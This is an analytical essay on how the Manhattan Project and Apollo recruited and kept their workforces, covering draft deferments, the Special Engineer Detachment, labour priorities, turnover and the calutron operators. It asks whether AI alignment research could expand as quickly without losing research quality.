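# How the Manhattan Project and Apollo were staffed, and whether alignment research could grow as fast

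## What is being compared

The United States government built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and landed people on the Moon through the Apollo programme in 1969. Both programmes found tens of thousands of technically trained people within a few years. AI alignment research, the technical work of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, is very small by comparison. Organisations that do technical AI safety, a somewhat wider label, had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, with part-timers counted as fractions of an FTE. Could alignment research grow as fast as the two government programmes did, and would the work still be good if it did?

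### The two programmes

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. President Roosevelt approved research on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. Roosevelt thought the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone possess them, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010). The work stayed mostly in university laboratories until August 1942, when the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run it. The Army's contractors built plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to separate uranium and at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium, while a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapon. Employment grew from almost nothing to 125,310 in 22 months. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft dropped bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks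 later. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts the cost at $2.2 billion.

In 1961, in response to Soviet successes in space, President Kennedy set Apollo's goal of landing a person on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. He gave the job to NASA, the civilian space agency, which was then three years old. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that NASA's annual budget grew from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, which was 5.3 per cent of all federal spending that year. Apollo itself cost nearly $20 billion. The workforce reached about 400,000, most of them employed by contractors, the firms and universities that did the work under government contract. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and five more crews landed by the end of 1972.

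### What alignment researchers do

Alignment research has no single sponsor, no deadline, and no single test that would show it had worked, as the bomb test in the New Mexico desert did for the Manhattan Project. Its researchers work in AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes. They study how AI systems come to behave in ways nobody intended, and look for methods of training, measurement and supervision that would prevent such behaviour or at least reveal it.

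A 2023 experiment by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI gives an idea of what an alignment project involves. Developers train language models partly on human judgements of which answers are good. That method runs into trouble if a model's answers become too difficult for people to judge, but nobody could study this directly in 2023 because no model was that capable in all areas. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small, weak model in place of the human judge. They trained it on correct answers, used it to label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, which contained many mistakes. Then they compared the result with a copy of the strong model that they had trained on correct answers. The strong model did better than the weak one, but not as well as the copy.

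Much of the work in such a project is ordinary machine-learning engineering. The harder part was probably seeing that a pair of existing models could serve as an analogy for a problem that had not yet arisen, and judging where the analogy fails.

### Five kinds of worker

A programme's total staff includes people whose jobs have little in common. The Manhattan District's own personnel history, which covers the years to 1946, describes recruits of almost every occupation, from common labourers to Nobel Prize winners. For Apollo, the Associated Press' *Apollo 11 moon landing had thousands working behind scenes* (2019) lists engineers, scientists, mechanics, divers, seamstresses and secretaries among the 400,000 workers. Five kinds of worker matter most for the comparison with alignment research.

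| Kind of worker | What the job is | In the two programmes | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building labourer | Puts up plants, housing and roads, with or without a skilled trade | Electricians, carpenters and common labourers at Hanford | Construction crews at data centres, who are outside the count of 600 |
| Plant operator | Runs finished equipment by a set procedure | Operators at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge | Staff who keep computing clusters running |
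| Technician | Makes, repairs and reads equipment for other people's experiments | Machinists, glassblowers and laboratory technicians | Programmers who run experiments to a specification |
| Engineer | Designs something that has to work, mostly from known principles | Designers of the Hanford plant and the Saturn rockets | Software engineers who build tests and put safety measures into products |
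| Research scientist | Finds out what nobody yet knows | Physicists who worked out which form of uranium splits | Researchers who devise and test new alignment methods |

Engineers and scientists were distinct groups inside NASA, though the borders between them were blurred and many people crossed them. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* treats them as the two most recognisable of the agency's communities, which competed for resources. In that account, engineers usually worked in teams to build hardware for a mission.

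The Manhattan Project's total workforce is a poor measure of how many research scientists it employed. Of the 125,310 people at work in June 1944, the Manhattan District lists 84,547, or two-thirds, under construction. It lists the other 40,763 under "operation and research", which combines physicists with people who watched dials at Oak Ridge. The total also rose and fell with construction. It peaked thirteen months before the first bomb test and had dropped by more than 20,000 by May 1945, even though operation and research had grown to almost 69,000.

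Los Alamos, the first place one would look for research scientists, "barely registers" on the District's employment chart, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). He puts it at a couple of thousand people at most. The chart covers contractors' employees and so leaves out soldiers, of whom Los Alamos had 2,261 by November 1945. Adding them roughly doubles the figure, but the total is still under 4 per cent of the peak, and many of the people at Los Alamos were guards, clerks and machinists.

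The total is lopsided because of the physics of uranium. By March 1940 John Dunning's group at Columbia University, working with Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota, had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235 and not the far more common uranium-238. Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the two forms differ only slightly in weight, so anyone who wanted a uranium bomb had to separate them on an industrial scale. A few people at two universities made the finding, but acting on it took the plants at Oak Ridge, with tens of thousands of builders and operators. If uranium-235 had been easier to separate, the Manhattan Project would have needed far fewer people, even though the scientific question that Dunning and Nier settled would have been the same.

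The builders still mattered to the science. Gosling points out that physicists could not test whether uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, as a bomb requires, until somebody gave them enriched samples. Alignment researchers also depend on large computers that other people build and run. But how fast a government can hire 80,000 construction workers is weak evidence of how fast it can hire physicists. The Manhattan District itself remarks that chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians were as hard to find as the much larger numbers of people with more common skills.

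### Counting people who come and go

Even for one kind of worker, two honest counts can differ several times over. Peak employment is the largest number of people at work at one moment, such as the 125,310 of June 1944. Cumulative employment is everyone whom a programme hires over its life, including those who leave. From another chart in the District's records, Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires up to the end of 1946, and he estimates that some 485,000 of them came before the war ended. The National Park Service accordingly credits the project to more than 500,000 people. (Strictly, the chart shows hires, so a labourer who quit and came back may count twice.)

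The gap between the two counts comes mostly from turnover, the share of a workforce that leaves in a given period. In the spring of 1944 an average of 20 per cent of Hanford's construction workers left each month. At that rate a site that needs 40,000 people has to hire 8,000 a month to stay that size. At Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, monthly turnover was 6.6 per cent in early 1945. A building site can keep running while losing a fifth of its people each month if new ones are useful within days. I would not expect a research group to manage this, because a newcomer may need months to learn what the problem is.

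The figure of 600 for technical AI safety is the number of staff at one time, so it should be compared with peak staffing. Comparing it with the total of half a million hires would exaggerate the difference about fourfold.

### Where researchers come from

A programme can get research scientists by conversion, which means moving people already trained in a nearby field into the new work, or by training new people. Tennessee Eastman used conversion when it staffed Oak Ridge with senior people from its own chemical plant at Kingsport and from the Eastman Kodak plants in Rochester, New York. Training new people involves a training lag, the years between paying for a student's education and getting a working researcher. A student who started a five-year doctorate when Kennedy announced the lunar goal in 1961 would have finished in 1966, when Apollo's workforce was already near full size. The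 Manhattan District had only three years from its founding to the end of the war, so it had to rely almost entirely on conversion for research scientists.

People who switch fields still need someone to teach them the new one. Mentor capacity is the number of newcomers that experienced researchers can supervise at one time. If each can supervise four, a hundred of them can take on four hundred newcomers, and doubling the budget does not change that number. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reports that a shortage of such supervisors is a major bottleneck for technical organisations, even where money is available. The evidence is impressions from interviews by an organisation that trains newcomers, but it comes from people who do the hiring.

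### Three meanings of "qualified"

Whether there are enough qualified people depends on what "qualified" means, and it has at least three meanings here. It can mean having a credential, such as a doctorate in physics or machine learning. It can mean being able to do a task that someone else has defined. Or it can mean being able to choose a research problem worth solving and lead the work on it.

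In the OpenAI experiment, a recent graduate in machine learning would have met the first standard on paper. A good programmer with no doctorate might have met the second by training the models and measuring the results correctly. The third standard applies to whoever decided that a weak model could stand in for a human judge and would have had to notice if the comparison was misleading.

Credentials are easy to count, but the employers whom MATS Research interviewed put much less weight on them than on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust. Some also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A headcount of the field doesn't measure the ability to lead research, which on these employers' account is both scarcer and hard to recognise.

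The answer to the staffing question can therefore depend on which meaning is used. If a credential is enough, the limit is how many people hold one and what it would cost to hire them away from other work. If the job is to carry out assigned tasks, a few months of supervised practice might be enough, provided that enough people can assign and check the work. If the job is to choose and lead research, money may help very little in the first few years. The three also depend on one another. A field that hired thousands of people who can carry out assigned tasks would still need enough people who can choose those tasks.

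## 1940–1945: How the Manhattan Project found its people

Nobody had built an atomic bomb in 1940, so the first scientists to work on one came from other parts of physics and chemistry, and most stayed on a university payroll. Vannevar Bush, who arranged this, was an electrical engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research foundation in Washington. In June 1940, more than two years before the Army took over the uranium work, President Roosevelt put him in charge of a new committee to direct military research. A year later the committee became part of a larger agency, also under Bush, called the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Bush signed contracts with universities and companies rather than building many government laboratories. The contractors went on employing their own people and charged the government for the cost.

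This saved a good deal of time, because a physicist could start work at a university that already had equipment, students and payroll staff, without resigning, joining the civil service or waiting for a new building. The Army kept the arrangement when it took over, and the Manhattan District credits its research contracts with bringing in many of the country's leading scientists. The District repaid the universities for salaries and generally let them follow their usual pay policies. On some small contracts, it asked only for a statement that the university was paying people as it always had. But the universities of Chicago and California had whole departments or laboratories working only on the bomb, and had to create new job titles and extra pay for shift work.

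The United States had few physicists to recruit. The American Physical Society had roughly 4,000 members around 1940, less than a twentieth of the number of construction workers on the Manhattan Project in June 1944, though membership is only a loose guide to the size of the profession. The project's main rival for physicists was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Bush's committee had set up in late 1940 to develop radar. The laboratory had nearly 4,000 staff of all kinds by 1945, and by a common estimate, about a fifth of the country's physicists worked there at some time during the war. The share who worked on the bomb is harder to state because the Manhattan District counted its physicists together with its plant operators.

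The radar laboratory started almost two years before the Army's bomb project. By the time the Army was recruiting in earnest, the armed forces had taken some of the trained people and industrial companies were holding on to others, so a relatively large share of the project's scientific staff were men just out of university. The Manhattan District adds that the problems were so new that hardly anyone else, apart from a few older professors, knew anything about them or could learn. It was explaining why it had kept so many young men out of the draft, so it had a reason to stress how few others could do the work. But it is at least plausible that experience mattered less than usual in a field that was a few years old.

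### What the scientists cost

University scientists probably got the largest pay rises of anyone on the project, by the Manhattan District's account. Universities had paid them modestly, but for nine or ten months' work a year, and professors could also earn book royalties and lecture fees. They had considerable freedom and some standing too. War work took most of this away, and they worked long hours beside engineers from industry who earned more. The District thought some of the salaries scientists asked for were too high, but paid them because it did not believe the project could succeed without these people.

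Despite its large budget, the Manhattan Project could not raise everyone's pay until its staff shortage went away. In October 1942 Congress passed an act to stabilise wages and salaries, and federal agencies then tried to hold pay at about that month's level. Contractors needed special approval to be reimbursed for a salary above $9,000 a year. The Manhattan District gave it in about 150 cases, for design engineers, industrial specialists and managers, at salaries of up to $26,500. The pay controls also seem to have restrained the project's own laboratories from bidding against one another for staff. Poaching between them became a common complaint once the war and the controls on manpower were over.

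### Taking people from other employers

Most experienced chemists, engineers and machinists already worked for companies with war contracts. Under the wartime rules, a worker who left a job where he was still needed could not normally take another for sixty days unless his employer gave him a certificate of availability, which gave the employer something close to a veto. The project's contractors first asked employers to release the people they wanted, with help from the District and from Bush's office. Large chemical companies often released key staff once the District told them that the need was vital. If a company refused, the District could go to the War Manpower Commission, the federal agency that controlled civilian labour. The Manhattan District explains that the Commission then issued the certificate over the employer's protest if the District insisted that the man would contribute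 more to the war by moving.

In October 1943 the Commission told its regional directors that they could do this even to employers working on urgent war programmes. The Manhattan District relied on this power late in 1944, when it needed 190 more machinists and toolmakers. It sent teams, each with an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent, to six of the Commission's regions, and they found the men within a month. They could recruit so quickly because the men had already spent years learning their trade, and the firms they left had to manage without them.

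The project also recruited people who did not yet have an employer. Samuel Arnold, a chemist and dean at Brown University, ran a recruiting programme at universities and colleges. The Manhattan District calls the programme an important source of technical staff but does not say how many people he found.

### Keeping young men out of the draft

Young graduates were easier to hire than established engineers, but the Army could draft them. The decision lay with 6,270 local draft boards, which could grant a deferment, postponing a man's service, if his civilian job was essential. Congress had forbidden deferments for whole occupations or plants, so each man needed his own case, and security rules prevented his employer from telling the board what he was working on.

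At first the Manhattan District left the problem of the draft to its contractors. It told them to hire men whom draft boards were not yet taking, especially fathers whose children were conceived before the attack on Pearl Harbor. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, intervened for only 31 young scientists and technicians. This policy broke down at the end of 1943. The boards had begun to draft fathers in October, which put thousands of the project's workers at risk of being drafted, and on 11 December the government revoked all deferments for men with dependants. State draft officials, who knew little about the project, were also growing uneasy about the number of deferments they had approved for it.

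By then the District had changed course. From 1 December, three Army officers reviewed every request, and the District argued for the ones they approved. It hired people who had worked in state draft offices and opened branches in New York, in Chicago and at Hanford. When the rules tightened again in January 1944 for men under 22, it obtained exceptions for 566 young scientists in four months. After May the hardest cases were men under 26, and it supported more than 2,000 of them. From February to August 1945 it certified over 5,700 deferments under a new national quota. The District's records show only one case in which it could neither get a deferment for a draft-age employee whom a contractor needed nor bring him back as a soldier.

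This effort was difficult because it involved 344 contractors and subcontractors, as well as draft boards in every state, and no competing employer could see why the project's chemists mattered more than its own. In June 1945 the Selective Service System, which ran the draft, surveyed sixteen government agencies and judged the Manhattan District the best at supporting only cases with merit. That rating reflects well on the District's paperwork but does not measure how good the men were at their jobs.

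The total number of applications also overstates the number of scarce specialists. The District approved 61,219 between December 1943 and the end of 1946, but more than 13,000 of these were renewals. Another 14,904 were for men whom the forces had rejected or would accept only for limited duties. The Manhattan District says it backed these men to control absenteeism, idleness and "job jumping". From December 1944, a board could draft a man who left his job without its consent, even if the forces had found him unfit. The District also refused to support persistent absentees and unauthorised strikers, however important they were to the project. So a deferment protected a man from the Army and gave him a strong reason to stay in his job and turn up for work.

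### The Special Engineer Detachment

Some draft boards would not defer young single men while they were drafting fathers from the same town. To keep such men in their jobs after they were drafted, the Army authorised the Special Engineer Detachment (SED), a unit of 334 enlisted men, on 22 May 1943 and began assigning drafted technicians to it. According to the Manhattan District, the Army kept them as soldiers because discharging them in wartime to work on a secret project would have caused resentment, and because it wanted military control over people who knew secrets. It later moved several hundred men into the reserve so that they could work for private firms in civilian clothes without drawing attention.

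The detachment soon took in men who had never worked on the project. Recruiters went through a national register of scientists, asked universities which of their graduates were now in the Army, and interviewed soldiers in camps. They also drew on the Army Specialized Training Program, which sent able soldiers to university. At the University of Maryland, 9 of 30 mechanical engineering graduates of the programme went to the Manhattan Project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Special Engineer Detachment* (2014).

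Monroe Messinger, a science graduate from New York, was studying civil engineering at the University of Illinois under the same programme when visitors from Washington questioned him about chemistry and photography without saying why. Late one night he was ordered to pack, and he boarded a train with about twenty other men, none of whom knew where they were going. After two weeks at a camp in Louisiana, the group had grown to 35, and the men had worked out by talking that they were all science graduates. They reached Los Alamos in a snowstorm, where J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told them they would work on something connected with an "Atomic Era". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, nobody had prepared proper accommodation for them.

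This way of recruiting would be hard to copy. The Army already had the men and a record of what they had studied, and it could move them without their agreement or even their knowledge. It didn't have to persuade them that the problem was interesting or match another employer's offer. It did have to choose them well, and their backgrounds varied. About two-thirds of the detachment's men at Oak Ridge held college degrees, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but only about 29 per cent did at Los Alamos at the end of 1943. Many of the others were skilled machinists, mechanics and electronics technicians.

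Accounts of the detachment's size differ widely. The Manhattan District says it had individually selected and obtained "over 3600" scientific and technical men by the bombing of Hiroshima, though it gives "over 3500" elsewhere in the same volume. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts the detachment at 1,823 men in 1945. Part of the gap is probably because the larger figure includes everyone recruited up to then, while the smaller one includes only the men serving at one time.

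That may not be the whole explanation. The museum also counts 1,257 SED men at Oak Ridge alone in September 1945. If 1,823 were the project's total, fewer than 600 would be left for Los Alamos, Chicago, New York and all other sites. But Los Alamos already had nearly 475 SED men by the end of 1943, and the Manhattan District had 1,917 enlisted men there in November 1945, not all of them technical. The figure of 1,823 may therefore describe a single site, or an early month of 1945. The better figure for how many technical soldiers the project found is 3,500. The District's peak of 4,976 enlisted personnel, on 1 November 1945, is too high because it includes military police, service troops and women in clerical posts.

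Tennessee Eastman could not find enough trained engineers for its uranium plant at Oak Ridge, so in early 1944 Groves arranged to borrow naval officers who had studied engineering, chemistry or physics. The first three arrived in March, and there were 143 by July. The Manhattan District intended them as a stopgap and began releasing them in November as civilian replacements arrived.

Soldiers who knew secrets were also difficult to transfer. If a man moved to another Army unit, the Manhattan District tracked each change of address until his discharge or death. It would not let the Army send him to Europe, or to any part of the Pacific where the enemy might capture him, although it made exceptions for men who had not seen highly classified material.

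### Companies that brought their own managers

The Army hired companies that already had management teams to run its plants, rather than recruiting managers one at a time. DuPont, the chemical manufacturer that built and ran Hanford, took many of its senior technical people and supervisors there from other parts of the company. Tennessee Eastman did the same at Oak Ridge. These managers had worked together before, and DuPont's had also run several munitions plants.

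They also brought their procedures. Tennessee Eastman had a scheme that graded every job, from janitor to works manager, by its physical effort, mental demands, responsibility, training and working conditions, and set a pay range for each grade. The Manhattan District reports that other companies operating plants at Oak Ridge adopted the same rates. DuPont used its existing personnel policies at Hanford with almost no changes. Nobody had to work out how to grade or pay thousands of operators while also learning to separate uranium, and this may have mattered about as much as the individual managers did.

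The companies sent recruiters to find operators with some skill in places where other war plants were cutting back, which they learned about from the Army, the War Manpower Commission and business friends. They hired less skilled workers as production trainees. The Manhattan District found that pay based on local rates in East Tennessee was too low, because many skilled workers had to come from the north. It secured a rise of 10 per cent for skilled maintenance workers in December 1943 and a further 5 per cent for all hourly workers in June 1944. Operators at Hanford, where the site was isolated and the work hazardous, earned about as much as construction workers. This was unusual enough to need approval from the official in charge of economic stabilisation.

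### Priority for building workers

In the first two years, construction needed far more people than operations did. Skilled tradesmen came mostly through the building unions of the American Federation of Labor, which knew where their members were and could send them to a job. The labourers' union had too few members to meet the demand, and by June 1943 the work at Oak Ridge risked falling behind schedule because of a shortage of common labourers.

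The Manhattan District then obtained what it describes as the first manpower priority of the war. In six southern states, one of the few regions with labour to spare, the United States Employment Service sent every suitable applicant to the project's interviewer before telling him about any other job. An official posted to Oak Ridge could also release men from employers whose work was not essential, even without the employers' consent. When the six states could not supply enough workers, the scheme spread to neighbouring areas. Hanford later received a similar nationwide arrangement.

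The project received its formal first-priority rating late. In September 1943 the government set up a general system of labour priorities for certain West Coast cities, which at first left out the bomb project. The Manhattan District dates its "Number 1" rating from the Commission to 21 June 1944, the month in which total employment peaked, and a further order in November gave it undisputed precedence. By then construction was already shrinking. The top rating therefore can't explain how the workforce reached 125,000. The regional and informal arrangements of 1943 contributed more to that growth, and the formal rating probably helped mainly with replacements and with trades still short of workers.

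Even with priority for applicants, the project still needed people to hire them. The Manhattan District thought the most effective method was to pay recruiters to travel a route set by the War Manpower Commission. They worked out of local employment offices and hired people on the spot. Employment office staff could also hire for the project, but they had many other duties. In one month at Hanford in late 1943, they made only 12 per cent of more than 9,000 hires, while the travelling recruiters made several times as many. By this stage, many of the new hires were replacing people who had left.

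Electricians were too scarce for any of this to work. By June 1944 Hanford and Oak Ridge needed 2,500 more to finish on time. Groves agreed on a plan with Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson and Edward Brown, the president of the electricians' union, under which employers would lend electricians to the project for ninety days. The electrical contractors' association cooperated, and the War Department published an appeal, explaining the need as fully as secrecy allowed. According to the Manhattan District, the plan supplied the electricians in about two months. The District then kept it going to find replacements for Oak Ridge. Employers presumably found it easier to lend electricians than to lose them permanently. Lending suited electrical work in particular because an electrician could wire a uranium plant without learning what it was for.

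The project also offered higher pay to attract workers where wage controls allowed it. The Manhattan District joined the electricians' union at Oak Ridge in asking for a rise from $1.50 to about $1.62 an hour. This exceeded the national limit, but the wage board approved it after military and civilian agencies vouched for the urgency. Common labourers' pay there rose from 50 to 62½ cents an hour in two steps. At Hanford, labourers started at a dollar an hour because nearby farm workers already earned at least that.

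### People who left

Hiring on this scale did not mean that people stayed. The Manhattan District measured turnover at three workforces, in each case over three months:

| Workforce | Period | Average monthly turnover | Peak employment | Resignations for each dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford construction | April to June 1944 | 20% | 43,800 | 3 |
| Oak Ridge construction | February to April 1944 | 17% | 46,600 | 2 |
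| Tennessee Eastman, Oak Ridge operations | January to March 1945 | 6.6% | 22,500 | 1.3 |

These rates are snapshots, although Wellerstein, who gives the ratio for Tennessee Eastman, presents them as averages for the District's whole existence. He notes that turnover varied a lot, reaching about 42 per cent among Oak Ridge construction workers in November 1945, when the building work was nearly over.

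Turnover at Tennessee Eastman was high, though lower than at the building sites. At 6.6 per cent a month, a plant has to hire about four people a year for every five jobs to stay the same size. The company could cope because it had broken the work into set procedures that a trainee could learn.

Few people said they were leaving over pay. Among those who resigned from construction at Hanford, 26 per cent gave illness as the reason, 19 per cent were moving elsewhere and 14 per cent had another job. Only 2 per cent named wages, though some of those with another job had presumably found a better-paid one. The Manhattan District attributes a quarter of the illness to excessive dust. At Tennessee Eastman, half of the women who resigned did so to move, which included moving to join a husband. Absenteeism was the most common reason for dismissal in all three workforces.

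Living conditions probably contributed more than these percentages show. Robert Bubenzer, a former Hanford production supervisor, described it as "almost like being in prison" in a 1986 interview quoted in a reader's comment on Wellerstein's article. He remembered heavy drinking, homesickness and several nervous breakdowns, and said depression was a big reason people left. The Army built cinemas, bowling alleys and dance halls at both sites. It also opened nurseries and persuaded shops in nearby towns to stay open in the evening so workers would not take a day off to shop.

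From August 1943, workers who resigned from Hanford or Oak Ridge had to have an exit interview. The interviewer tried to talk good workers into staying, or offered them a different job on the same site. Hanford also gave its skilled workers a bonus equal to the cost of their journey there after three months of good attendance, and the same amount again after another three.

Longer hours may have helped more. In August 1943 DuPont cut the working week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and turnover rose sharply among electricians, steamfitters and other scarce trades. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week. The Manhattan District reports that turnover then fell and recruitment improved because workers took home more pay. This is a single before-and-after comparison from the organisation Groves commanded, it reflects well on him, and other things were changing at Hanford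 that autumn. But the explanation makes sense, because hourly rates were largely fixed and overtime was the simplest way to raise earnings. Strikes mattered little by comparison. Up to the end of 1946, construction lost about a tenth of one per cent of its potential working time to them.

### What the totals contain

The records of hiring and leaving agree fairly well with the payroll. The chart from which Wellerstein takes his 610,000 hires also shows more than 560,000 departures up to the end of 1946, which should leave a little under 50,000 people. The payroll for December 1946 shows 41,060, which is close enough for numbers read off a graph. His estimate of 485,000 hires before the war ended is less certain, because it assumes that the project replaced about 17 per cent of its workforce every month. He chose that rate because it came closest to reproducing the total number of hires. If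 turnover was lower during the war and rose sharply afterwards, as the Oak Ridge figure for November 1945 suggests it did in construction, the wartime total would be somewhat smaller.

The monthly payroll is firmer, and it shows how quickly one kind of workforce gave way to another. These are the Manhattan District's figures for contractors' employees:

| Month | Construction | Operation and research | Total |
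|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| December 1944 | 46,726 | 61,449 | 108,175 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |

Between April 1944 and May 1945, construction lost almost 53,000 people while operation and research gained 35,000. Many building workers took jobs in operations or maintenance when their own work ran out. Wellerstein estimates that even at its peak the project employed only about 0.2 per cent of the American labour force. The country could spare that many workers, but it was much shorter of electricians, toolmakers and physicists, and most of the special measures went into finding people like these.

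The records allow only a partial breakdown by kind of worker:

| Kind of worker | Main ways of finding them | Recorded number |
|---|---|---|
| Building labourer | Unions for skilled trades; travelling recruiters and labour priorities for others | 84,547 in all construction jobs, June 1944 |
| Plant operator | Recruiters, often near plants that were cutting back; trainees | Part of the 40,763 in operation and research, June 1944 |
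| Technician | Forced releases; the SED | Part of the 3,500 or more technical soldiers obtained by August 1945 |
| Engineer | Transfers within companies; releases; the SED; the Navy | 143 naval officers in July 1944, some of them scientists; no full count |
| Research scientist | University contracts; campus recruiting; the SED | No separate count |

As a rough minimum, the project recruited a few thousand young technical workers, most of whom had done their basic training in science or a trade before they joined. The Manhattan District obtained over 3,500 technical soldiers by August 1945. Between May 1944 and February 1945, it also supported deferments for more than 2,000 civilians under 26 in what it called highly essential work. Some men may be in both groups, and not all of the civilians were scientists or engineers. Neither group includes older professors or the engineers whom DuPont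 and Tennessee Eastman transferred. The District's history covers recruitment at Los Alamos in a separate volume.

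## How well the Manhattan Project's recruits performed

The Manhattan Project built the bombs the government had asked for, and all three that it exploded in the summer of 1945 worked. That doesn't prove its recruits were good, because the project had enough money to pursue several ways of separating uranium and two bomb designs at once, and could have succeeded despite a fair amount of poor work. Whether fast hiring lowered quality has to be judged separately for each kind of worker. Records from the time exist for some kinds, but for others the only evidence is a memoir or a story that later writers repeat without figures.

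### The women who ran the separators

Tennessee Eastman's uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Y-12, had 1,152 machines called calutrons, according to the National Archives' *The Calutron Girls*. Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley, developed them. A calutron gave uranium atoms an electric charge and shot them through a magnetic field in a vacuum. The field bent the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238, so the two landed in different places. Operators had to watch each machine's dials and correct its settings around the clock.

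Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, worried that operating the calutrons at the Y-12 plant might take "hundreds or even thousands of PhDs", according to the American Nuclear Society's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025). Tennessee Eastman instead hired young women from the region, many of them straight from high school. The National Park Service puts their number at 10,000. That figure may count everyone who ever did the job rather than the number employed at one time, because the plant's whole workforce peaked at about 22,500.

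Operators could learn the job because Lawrence's scientists had already done the difficult part. The scientists ran the machines first, removing faults and raising output to a reasonable level before handing them over. An operator then had to keep the readings where her instructors had told her to, and call a supervisor if she couldn't. She didn't need to know what uranium was, and the company didn't tell her. The plant had so many similar machines that a procedure, once worked out, could be reused hundreds of times.

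The best-known evidence that the women did this well is a contest with Lawrence's scientists. In Nichols's account, he compared production figures and told Lawrence that the "hillbilly" girls were getting more out of the machines than the scientists were. Lawrence answered that his men were experimenting with improvements, but he agreed to a week-long race, and his side lost. Nichols thought the women won because they had learned, like soldiers, to follow instructions without asking why, while the scientists stopped to investigate every small movement of a dial. The Department of Energy (2018) gives much the same explanation.

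This is an anecdote, usually told without output figures. Accounts differ on where the losing team worked. The Tennessee Encyclopedia puts the scientists at Berkeley, while Nichols's version seems to put them at Oak Ridge. Even if the story is accurate, the race tested only who could keep finished machines running steadily for a week. Lawrence's excuse may well have been true, since experiments reduce output in the short run and somebody had to do them to improve the machines.

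The production record is better evidence. These operators ran the plant when it separated the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The plant had problems at every stage of construction and production, as the American Nuclear Society notes, but some of the worst had nothing to do with the operators. In late 1943, for example, short circuits in the magnets stopped the first set of machines, and the manufacturer had to repair the coils.

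Recruits with little technical schooling could also be capable. Ruth Huddleston, one of the operators, had skipped a grade, left high school at 16 and taught children at a mining camp, according to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*. In 1944 she was working in a hosiery mill and still hoped to go to college. She is only one case, but the region probably had many more able recruits than their qualifications suggested, since people like her were working in its mills.

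### Feynman's computing group

Technicians at Los Alamos did more varied work than the Oak Ridge operators. Some calculated how an implosion bomb would behave. In such a bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Nobody could solve the equations for the shock wave directly, so the laboratory worked through them numerically in many small time steps. It used IBM punched-card machines, which businesses normally used for accounting. The technicians carried decks of cards from one machine to the next, and each full cycle advanced the simulated explosion by one step.

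Many of the operators were technical soldiers from the SED. Richard Feynman, then a physicist in his twenties, took over supervision of their work in 1945. Feynman says in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Army had not told them what the numbers meant, and the work went very slowly. Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the work to them. The men then began to invent better methods, worked at night and no longer needed supervising. Feynman says they finished three problems in the nine months before his talk and nine in the three months after it, which would be a ninefold increase in speed.

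This is Feynman's recollection, from a talk he gave about thirty years later, and two historians at Los Alamos have since published figures that only partly support it. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, finds that the group finished fewer than one problem a month at first, none in March 1945, and twelve from April to July. Output in those last four months was three to four times the 1944 pace, which is a large improvement but much less than Feynman remembered.

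Other things had changed too. Stanley Frankel, who had set up the operation, had become so absorbed in what the machines could do that he neglected the work, and the laboratory moved him to another group in January 1945. New IBM machines, in use since November 1944, could multiply three numbers at once, and two of them could divide. Operators had previously divided by looking up a reciprocal on another card. The men also had almost a year's practice by then.

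Archer thinks most of the gain came from running up to three problems at a time, with cards of a different colour for each, so that fewer machines stood idle. This increased the number of problems finished but didn't make any single one faster. Lewis credits the soldiers with the idea and says they had it after Feynman's talk. If Lewis is right, knowing the purpose may have helped indirectly, by giving them a reason to look for improvements.

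The group's later method for correcting errors is more impressive than the totals. Shortly before the first bomb test, the laboratory needed a result for the final design within about a month. The group dropped all its other problems, but an error in the cards normally meant going back and repeating everything after it. The men noticed that an error at first affected only the neighbouring cards, then spread outwards by one card each cycle. They therefore recalculated only about ten cards around the mistake, which went through the machines faster than the full deck of fifty and caught up with the main calculation. Feynman says he had been away for three days when they worked this out, and that they told him to leave them alone.

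None of these operators had used punched-card equipment before, but the Army had selected them for ability. Archer reports that the SED averaged 133 on the Army's general aptitude test, the highest of any unit. One of the operators, John Kemeny, later helped invent the programming language BASIC. Their teacher, Naomi Livesay, was a mathematician and the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on the machines. She trained and supervised a staff of about twenty. The calculation's designers had also made it insensitive to small errors, so the operators had to correct only the mistakes that mattered.

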